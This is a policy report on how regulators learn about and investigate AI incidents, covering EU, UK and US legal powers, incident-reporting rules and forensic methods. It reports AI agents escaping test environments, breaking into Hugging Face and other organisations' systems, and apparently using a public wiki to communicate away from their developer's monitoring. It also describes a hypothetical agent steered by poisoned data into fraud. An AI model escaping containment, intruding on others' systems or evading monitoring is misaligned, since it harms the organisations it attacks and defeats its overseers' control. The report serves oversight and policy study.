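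Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv what the Commission had asked AI developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission wanted to know how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It left out some developers of advanced models because it had already been in close contact with them.

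More than thirty companies received questions about copyright. They had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. The Commission could see which summaries were missing, so it could enforce this requirement without access to a model and without waiting for an incident.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives another and then risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out that the Commission can fine a company for refusing, without proving any other breach.

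The next requests followed incidents in the summer, when AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By 9 October, the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). The companies had already given it documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

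The move from voluntary to formal requests matters legally because the first ground for an evaluation requires the information obtained under Article 91 to be insufficient. Gaps in documents that a company volunteered don't meet that requirement, but inadequate replies to a formal request would. The Commission could have used the systemic-risk ground from August, but a record of unanswered questions would be easier to defend in court.

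By late November the public knew more about what the Commission was asking: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions cover much of what a resident inspector would already know.

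On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the case on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

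Under the implementing rules, the Commission can request information, evaluate a model and demand changes before it opens proceedings. Opening proceedings would bring it closer to imposing a fine but wouldn't give it any new access.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

OpenAI and Anthropic were testing their models when the incidents happened, so the Act may not apply to the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

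Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads this as exempting tests before release, and adds that the Act's duty to report serious incidents is tied to market access. OpenAI's model was unreleased, so on this reading the company had no obligations to the EU for the test itself. The exception for real-world testing probably doesn't help the Commission's case, even though the agents attacked real systems. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, which a company runs to gather data, and an escape hardly fits that definition. MLex (2026) reported in September that it was unclear how the exception applies to a model that breaks out of its test environment, and that lawmakers and legal experts were asking whether the Act needed an update.

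On the opposite reading, the Act governs how a company manages risk while it develops a model, and an escape is evidence of bad management. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans took roughly this view, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act also makes a provider tell the Commission once it knows that a model still in development will be among the most powerful, which would be a strange requirement in a law that applied only after release. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run.

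Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reads the Act as applying once a company deploys a system, whether to customers or only to its own staff, so the exemption would end when internal use begins. This reading would close much of the gap that Kwon and Casper found around internal models. It applies less clearly to these incidents, because a hacking test is more naturally seen as testing than as deployment. It would apply more clearly if a developer's agents caused harm while doing the company's ordinary work.

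The wording of Article 2(8) seems to favor exempting a single test of an unreleased model. The case for exempting a company's general arrangements for containing and securing its models is much weaker, since the same arrangements often protect models already on sale. The exemption also wouldn't cover tests of a model already on the market.

The dispute matters more for fines than for information. Both companies sell models in the EU, and the Commission may ask for whatever it needs to assess their compliance. It could learn a great deal about the escapes and still lose in court when it tried to fine the companies. If the courts adopt the exempting reading, the Commission will also have trouble inspecting any model before release, even though Article 92 does not limit inspections to released models.

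### Platforms, online services and deceptive businesses

Three older sets of powers show other ways to arrange access. None was designed for language models, but each applies to some of the same companies.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The Commission can ask them for the data it needs to monitor compliance, and for explanations of how they design and test their algorithms. It can also inspect premises and order companies to preserve documents, and it doesn't have to open proceedings first. Platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can obtain internal data to study systemic risks, but the AI Act gives them no comparable right.

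In practice, regulators have made their most intrusive demands after they already suspected a problem. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023. Thirteen months later, it asked X for internal documents about its recommendation system and ordered it to preserve documents about future changes. It also demanded access to some of X's commercial interfaces so that officials could study directly how X moderates content and how accounts go viral. The demands covered a running system as well as documents, though that system ranked posts rather than holding conversations. In January 2026, the Commission opened another investigation of X, over the chatbot Grok, after users had caused a public scandal by getting it to produce sexualised images of real people.

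Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 comes closest to letting a regulator watch deployed systems. Ofcom can require a service to let Ofcom staff remotely view its systems and algorithms operating in real time, or watch test results as they come in. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice, but it doesn't have to suspect a breach. It can also require a report from an outside expert, at the company's expense, to investigate a possible breach or understand the risk of one.

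Because a company gets a week to prepare, the power is better for understanding a system than for catching misconduct. It also reaches only the services the Act covers, mainly search engines, pornography sites and services where users share content. As passed in 2023, the Act leaves out a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search several websites or databases, and can't produce pornography. The lender's chatbot would almost certainly fall outside it. A foreign company may also refuse to comply. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its requests, after 4chan had challenged Ofcom's authority in an American court.

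In the United States, the FTC has no right to enter a company or connect to its model, but in an investigation it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers and testimony. The agency needs reason to believe that the recipient has relevant information, but not that the recipient has broken the law. In November 2023 the commissioners authorised such demands for AI investigations for ten years, which made them quicker to issue. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

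Section 6(b) of the FTC Act requires even less, because it lets the agency order companies to file reports for a study with no enforcement purpose. In January 2024 the FTC used it to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, particularly for harm to children. The FTC usually keeps these studies to fewer than ten companies, because including ten or more would require approval from the White House budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act.

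That habit suits frontier AI, where there are few developers to ask, but it makes the power less useful for finding a small bias spread across fifty lenders. The studies are also slow. The FTC sent questions to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. A study on that schedule would describe AI models long since replaced.

An investigative demand can cover electronically stored information, so the FTC could argue that it covers a model's weights. The FTC is not publicly known to have obtained weights this way. In a detailed 2023 demand that leaked to the press, it asked OpenAI how the company trained its models and dealt with false statements about people. OpenAI could answer those questions in writing. The FTC also has no authority over banks, so it could pursue the lender only if the lender were not a bank.

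### What California and New York see

American state laws on frontier AI mostly let officials see what companies write about themselves. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, large developers must publish the procedures they use to manage catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The state also receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use of models, and reports of critical safety incidents.

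SB 53 does not give regulators the power to test a model or enter a company's offices. The state's attorney general could use general subpoena powers to obtain the full version of a published document, but someone would first need a reason to look, and the documents a company publishes are unlikely to contain one.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern and adds a register of large developers. It places a new office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks routinely. But the Act does not give the office a right to inspect developers' files like the one bank examiners have.

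### Where suspicion is necessary

The table compares what each law allows with what regulators are known to have done.

| Law | Works without suspicion | Needs a trigger | Known use on a model or running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models | Requests for information; evaluation of the most powerful models for systemic risk | Evaluation of other models; interim measures; fines | None by 6 December 2026 |
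| EU AI Act, systems | Documents and data; inspections | Source code; a formal AI Office investigation | None by 6 December 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | Data, explanations of algorithms, inspections, yearly audits | Formal proceedings and fines | Access to X's interfaces in 2025 |
| Online Safety Act | Information notices; remote viewing | Expert reports, for a possible failure or a risk of one; fines | No well-known case |
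| FTC Act | Company studies | Investigative demands, within an investigation | None publicly known |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Published procedures and confidential summaries | Subpoenas under general state law | None; neither law provides for it |

In Europe and Britain, a lack of legal authority no longer adequately explains why regulators wait. The Commission can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, and examine the most powerful models, before anyone suspects a breach. It used these powers promptly, and its questions in August went beyond the summer's incidents. But every known use under the AI Act has produced only documents, which the company selects and writes. In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November, three civil-society groups ask the EU to take the remaining enforcement steps, from evaluations to fines, and to build the capacity to verify what providers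 declare about themselves.

The officials who have examined frontier models most closely, those at Britain's AI Security Institute, have so far relied on developers' consent rather than any of these powers. The Commission can compel a developer, but after four months of enforcement it is too early to tell whether it will.

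## How regulators learn that something has gone wrong

A regulator that can't watch AI systems as they run has to hear about problems from somebody else, such as the company, a customer, an employee or a journalist. Someone has to notice the problem, realise that AI caused it and decide to report it. The report then has to reach an office that will act on it.

Each step loses cases, and the losses multiply. Suppose a hiring tool unfairly rejects 1,000 applicants. If 5% of them suspect the tool, 10% of those complain and a quarter of the complaints reach the right agency, the expected number of complaints is

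1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 1.25

An agency that waited for complaints might hear from one person and take the case for a one-off.

### What companies have to report

A company is often the first to know that its own system has failed, so several laws require it to report the worst failures. The table compares four of these duties. Illinois's SB 315 will start at the beginning of 2027 with the same 72-hour deadline as New York's law (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*).

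| Law | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or, for the systems it supervises, the AI Office | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026 on paper, later in practice |
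| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models, to the new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result, which the AI system may cause directly or indirectly. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) lists the results that count: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

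For the most powerful models, the code of practice defines "without undue delay" in days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a company that follows the code has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category matters because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches.

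The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems could cover the lender's chatbot. In its draft guidance of September 2025, the Commission gave a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment as an example of a reportable incident. Article 73 requires the provider to report once it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did, and in any event within 15 days of learning of the incident. But the duty works much better for a sudden failure than for a statistical pattern. A single lender may have too few customers to spot a small gap between groups, so it may never learn that it has something to report.

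It also has little to apply to yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. The amended text on EUR-Lex delays them until August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which is later than for lending. Until the rules apply, a provider can plausibly say that it has no high-risk system.

The American definition is narrower. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, with four categories. Three require harm: an injury or death after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, an injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Under these three categories, a developer whose most dangerous model was stolen would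 have nothing to report until somebody got hurt, and by then the authorities would probably know.

The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

### Three incidents in 2026

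In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also reported the incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

One argument that it did not is that the harm was limited. Nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed, and Fischer and Presta think the damage arguably fell short of serious harm to property. But the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines aren't binding, but OpenAI had signed the code of practice, which sets a deadline for this kind of event. A company that relies on the code to show that it complies with the Act can hardly ignore that deadline.

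The other argument is that the Act didn't cover the model. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This goes further than the Act's exemption for research, because an unreleased model wouldn't legally be a general-purpose model. But Arnold and Llerena report that the agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released. If Sol was already on the European market, the argument fails for that model. According to act legal, the code's reporting commitments also apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment.

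Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report, but Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable, though future ones may not be. For a company that had signed the code, the case for reporting seems stronger, although a court that looked only at the Act might disagree.

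Under the American definition, only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena take its conditions in turn:

- The models got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts in July didn't show whether they tried to hide it, so it is unclear whether they deceived anyone.
- The test was meant to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so it probably wasn't designed to provoke an attack on a real company.
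- With no injuries and limited financial loss, it is hard to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

A company has to settle all of these questions before it knows whether it must file a report. This order is backwards, because a regulator needs the report to start asking them. According to Fischer and Presta, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition by the end of November.

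The second incident became public in September, when independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw there. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempted attack. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*).

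If the researchers are right, this looks like a less successful version of the Hugging Face attack, and the public had an obvious interest in knowing about it. But the Act's definition requires a harmful result, and nobody has shown that the agents damaged RubyGems or got into anything private, so OpenAI probably didn't have to report it. The dispute over the facts is a bigger problem for the regulator than the legal question, because a deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident never starts if the company says it can't confirm the incident happened.

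In the third incident, the strangest and least damaging, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv found that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office either. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) discusses what appears to be the same event and places the agents' use of a wiki below the Act's threshold. That is hard to dispute, since messages on a wiki don't injure anyone or bring down a power grid. The American definition comes slightly closer to covering the incident. If the agents chose the wiki because OpenAI wasn't watching it, they may have deceived their developer to avoid monitoring, but OpenAI would have to report this only if there were also evidence of a higher risk of catastrophe.

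The wiki may still have been the most useful warning of the three. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications between agents during testing in May and let training continue. If so, people inside the company saw a sign of trouble about two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and no law clearly required them to tell anyone.

### Why a company might stay silent

Safety researchers call an event that could have caused harm but didn't a near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and counts near misses among the information that reporting systems can collect. The code of practice calls for them only as background, when they are connected to a serious incident the company is already reporting.

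Wei and Heim explain why a law can't simply demand more reports. Some reporting systems are meant to help an industry learn from its mistakes, and others to help a regulator punish them. Few do both, because people who expect a fine are less willing to volunteer what went wrong. The AI Office receives incident reports and can also fine the companies that send them. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is not a promise of immunity.

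A company that cared only about money would report an incident when

c < d · F

where c is the cost of the scrutiny that a report attracts, d the chance that the truth comes out anyway, and F the extra penalty for having kept quiet. If scrutiny would cost $10 million, the chance of exposure is one in five and the penalty is $30 million, silence is cheaper. The maximum fine for failing to report under Article 73 rises with worldwide turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, so for a large developer it could be far more than $30 million. But a vague definition brings F close to zero in borderline cases, because the company can argue that it didn't owe a report.

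Companies sometimes report more than they have to, as OpenAI may have done over Hugging Face. It also published a technical account of that incident and, in September, announced a new internal framework for reporting misbehaviour faster. Companies presumably do this partly to protect their reputation and partly in the hope of avoiding stricter laws. But they choose when and where to send voluntary reports. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but took a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

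### Victims, researchers and journalists

Outsiders raise the chance of exposure, d, which makes companies more likely to report. They can do this only where an AI system leaves traces they can see. Hugging Face had a security team and its own server logs. The RubyGems researchers could study activity on a public registry, but they couldn't read the agents' instructions or reasoning, which would have helped establish what the agents were trying to do. A person who gets worse loan advice than her neighbour has no logs to check and nothing to compare the advice with.

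Journalists can force a disclosure once they have a lead. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. According to Fischer and Presta, Google told the public almost two months later, after the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. But the newspaper needed a source, and reporters would rather cover a dramatic hack than a small difference in loan prices.

The code of practice is meant to connect these channels to the companies. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users, business customers and third parties a clear way to report problems. This helps companies find out what their models have done, but the information still goes first to the company, which decides whether the event is serious enough to pass on.

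Public incident databases avoid that filter by taking reports from anyone. Wei and Heim consider them a good start, but find they often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident and have little industry support. Participation is broader in aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. An AI equivalent would take reports separately from providers, cloud hosts, lenders and customers, since each sees a different part of the system.

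### Insiders

Employees can report things that no outsider could notice, such as a test result that managers chose to ignore. An employee who reports a problem risks their career in an industry with few large employers, and may have signed an agreement that restricts what they can disclose. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from taking concerns to regulators.

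California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain staff. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it. But the law protects employees only if they reasonably believe that the company has broken it or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw agents chatting on a wiki would have to decide whether that qualified. The law might not protect a colleague with a different job who came across the wiki by accident.

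The AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous tips in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Signatories to the code of practice should also protect whistleblowers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. European law probably offers an engineer in San Francisco little protection against dismissal. A tip can still be very valuable, because it can give the AI Office the name of a document to request.

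### Complaints and New York City's hiring law

Members of the public can complain to a national authority if they think someone has broken the AI Act. For models, the Act gives an explicit right of complaint only to companies that build systems on them. The lender could therefore complain about its provider's model, while its customers could complain about the chatbot. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to investigate. The authority must give well-founded reasons, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act.

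New York City has tried enforcing an AI law mainly through complaints. Its Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

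The required audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of the applicants in one group and 40% in the group it selects most often, the first group's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. A rejected applicant can't calculate the ratio, because she knows only her own result.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, to test what an ordinary job seeker could find out. The students found bias audits for 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates for 13.

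These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer that uses no such tool has nothing to publish, and one that uses software as a minor aid can decide that its tool doesn't substantially assist the decision. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have concluded that the law didn't apply to them.

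The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. From July 2023 to June 2025, the department received only two complaints about hiring tools. When the auditors made test calls about such tools to 311, the city's telephone line for reporting problems, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The sample is too small to describe the whole city, but because both teams looked at the same employers, the difference reflects how the department searched more than which companies it chose.

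None of this required access to a model. Anyone could see online that an audit was missing, and the main unknown was whether the employer used a covered tool. The city could find out by requiring employers to declare their tools, including those they consider exempt. The two complaints give almost no indication of how common violations are, because job applicants rarely know that software rejected them and most of those who called may have reached the wrong office.

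### What car crashes add

Crash reporting for automated vehicles has a much clearer trigger. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving or advanced driver-assistance system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash counted as serious if somebody died or went to hospital, a vehicle had to be towed, an airbag inflated, or a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The company had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to update its report. A 2025 amendment extended the one-day deadline to five days.

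A company can tell whether it must report a crash from facts such as whether an airbag inflated. It doesn't have to decide whether its software caused the crash, or whether the crash shows a higher risk to the public. The 30-second rule also stops a company from avoiding a report by having the system switch itself off just before impact. If AI laws used a trigger like this, lawyers would have much less to argue about after an event like the Hugging Face attack.

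A company can report a crash only if it knows about it. In roughly the first ten months of reporting, manufacturers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, 273 of them involving Teslas. NHTSA warned against using these numbers to rank manufacturers, partly because some manufacturers receive crash data automatically from their cars, while others may learn of a crash only from a customer. A company with better monitoring can therefore look more dangerous because it reports more of its crashes. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because it had reported many crashes months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection.

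The company involved in an incident also writes the account of it. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise met the deadline for reporting the crash, but its first report and its ten-day update described the collision and left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, staff tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless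 permits on 24 October. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 fine after admitting in a criminal case that it had filed a false report.

The trigger had worked, since NHTSA knew about the crash within a day and could ask for the evidence. A comparable rule for AI might require a report whenever a company's agent enters another organisation's computer system without permission, whatever the damage. That rule would have covered the incidents involving Hugging Face, the Australian portal and Gemini's three victims. Whether it covered RubyGems would still depend on the disputed facts, and it might not cover the wiki, because public wikis often let anyone post.

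Such a rule would also need to specify what evidence companies must submit with the report. Arnold and Llerena note that current state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, which makes regulators rely even more on the company's candour than they did with the crash reports. They suggest a short first notice, a fuller report once the company has contained the incident, and powers for the authorities to investigate. If NHTSA had automatically received the full video with Cruise's first report, it could have learned about the dragging without relying on Cruise to disclose it.

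## How investigators reconstruct what an AI system did

Once regulators had the full video of the Cruise crash, they could see that the car had dragged the pedestrian. An AI agent's decisions can't be filmed, so investigators have to piece events together from logs, stored documents and model files, some of which may have changed or disappeared by the time they arrive.

### One incident, three investigators

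*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) divides this kind of investigation into four steps. Investigators collect the evidence, preserve it so they can prove nobody has altered it, analyse it to find the cause, and report what they found and how sure they are.

Their running example is invented but resembles the case of the lender's chatbot. A financial advice firm uses an AI agent built by an outside provider. The agent has a system prompt, access to clients' past conversations, and a retrieval store, a collection of documents it searches before answering. It can also carry out transactions, subject to automatic checks. Over several weeks it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction.

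The cause may be bad examples planted in the data used to fine-tune the model, a false document put in the retrieval store, or instructions hidden in text that the agent read. It may also be a model update that changed the agent's behaviour, or checks on transactions that were too weak. The provider, the firm and a regulator each investigate, but they have very different levels of access.

| Step | Provider (white-box) | Firm (grey-box) | Regulator (black-box) |
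|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Weights, fine-tuning data and training settings | Logs, prompts, client conversations, retrieval store, records of transactions and checks | Reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over |
| Preserve | Signed fingerprints of the weights and data | Dated copies of the store and logs | Transcripts and the version name the provider reports |
| Analyse | Links the steering to planted fine-tuning examples | Shows that the suspect document alone doesn't reproduce the behaviour and that the checks ran as configured | Shows a harmful pattern using an imitation of the model, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or its inputs |
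| Report | High confidence | Medium confidence | Low confidence |

The regulator may have to decide on a penalty, yet it has the weakest evidence. It depends on two companies that may each prefer to blame the other. In the example, the provider finds the fault in its own training data and shares the finding, but a real provider might be slower to check that data.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign the regulator black-box access because outsiders usually start with nothing else. A regulator with legal powers like the European Commission's could get grey-box or even white-box access, but only if it uses those powers while the evidence still exists. Even with white-box access, investigators may not get an answer, because methods that trace a model's behaviour to particular training examples are approximate for large models, and another expert may struggle to repeat the result. Investigators also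 have to consider whether the system gave harmful advice while working as built, without anyone attacking it.

The table's confidence levels are therefore illustrative rather than measured. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow "a first scaffold", and nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations.

### Which evidence disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a machine's memory and ending with its archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar order for AI.

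The contents of the chips that run the model, including its activations, disappear first, since the next request may overwrite them. The assembled context, which is the full text the model received for one answer, disappears almost as quickly. It includes the system prompt, the customer's message and any retrieved documents, and it is usually lost when the request ends unless somebody has arranged to save it. Messages in transit between the agent and its tools disappear just as quickly, and the server's working memory doesn't last much longer.

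Investigators can usually recover logs if the company had logging switched on. The retrieval store and the agent's memory last longer than logs, but they keep changing, so a copy made in September may not show what the agent read in June. The weights are fairly stable, and the training data and the records of how the company used it are the most stable.

The evidence that lasts longest is usually the hardest for outsiders to reach. The provider holds the weights and training data, which may best explain why the agent misbehaved. The short-lived evidence is easier for the firm and its clients to reach, but it survives only if somebody was recording before anything went wrong. If a client of the advice firm complains after three months, the provider may have deleted its logs and the firm may have edited the retrieval store many times. A regulator might have to start with little more than the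 client's screenshots.

### Why running the system again may not help

The obvious experiment is to give the agent the same task and see whether it does the same thing. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, and in an agent small differences add up. Suppose the agent made 30 choices on its way to the unauthorised transaction, and each has a 90% chance of coming out the same way on a second run. The chance of repeating the whole sequence is

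0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. A replay that ends harmlessly therefore says very little about what happened the first time. An investigator can run the task hundreds of times and count how often it goes wrong, but this shows only that the system is capable of the failure, and not what caused it on that particular day. Saving the random seed helps, but not enough, because websites and databases that the agent consulted may return something different on the second run.

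Updates make a replay even less useful, because the regulator may be testing a later version of the model. The regulator in the invented case discovers this, but might never have known if the provider had updated the model without announcing it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that investigators need "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an observed behaviour to the exact model, configuration, retrieved material and surrounding system that produced it. The cryptographic proofs used in FlashProve and similar systems could verify which model ran, but they wouldn't show which documents were in the retrieval store. Companies could more cheaply write a fingerprint of each component into every log entry, although outsiders would then have to trust the log.

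### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU AI Act requires some of this evidence. Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, in enough detail to help identify risks and trace how the system worked. Article 19 requires providers to keep the resulting logs. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control, and to inform the provider and the authorities if they identify a serious incident.

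These duties cover only high-risk systems, so they are among the rules the EU has postponed. They don't apply to general-purpose models in their own right or to developers' internal tests. Each company keeps only its own logs, so an investigator may have to match a lender's records with a provider's without a shared reference number.

The articles also leave unclear how detailed a log must be. For most systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require a log to contain the assembled context or identify the exact model version, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that it doesn't define any form of version attestation. A lender could log every question and answer, believe it had complied, and still be unable to show which document led to the bad advice.

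### How a court obtained ChatGPT's logs

A court can order a company to keep its logs even when no law requires it to. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for using its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined it. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how the chatbot used their work.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete. Three days later, she refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *OpenAI*. OpenAI normally removes chats from its systems within 30 days after users delete them, but now it had to keep them. The lawsuit was almost seventeen months old by then, so many of the chats users had deleted since it began had probably been permanently removed.

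In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and argued that it broke privacy promises to users based only on speculation that the publishers might find something useful. The preservation order covered consumer accounts and most business customers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, as well as customers with zero data retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI put the preserved logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

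The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general preservation duty as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold the data it had already set aside and keep saving the logs of accounts connected with about ninety listed websites. The agreement exempted logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain from the general duty to hold old data. The exemption protected European users' privacy, but it also means that a European regulator can't rely on the American case to have preserved evidence for it.

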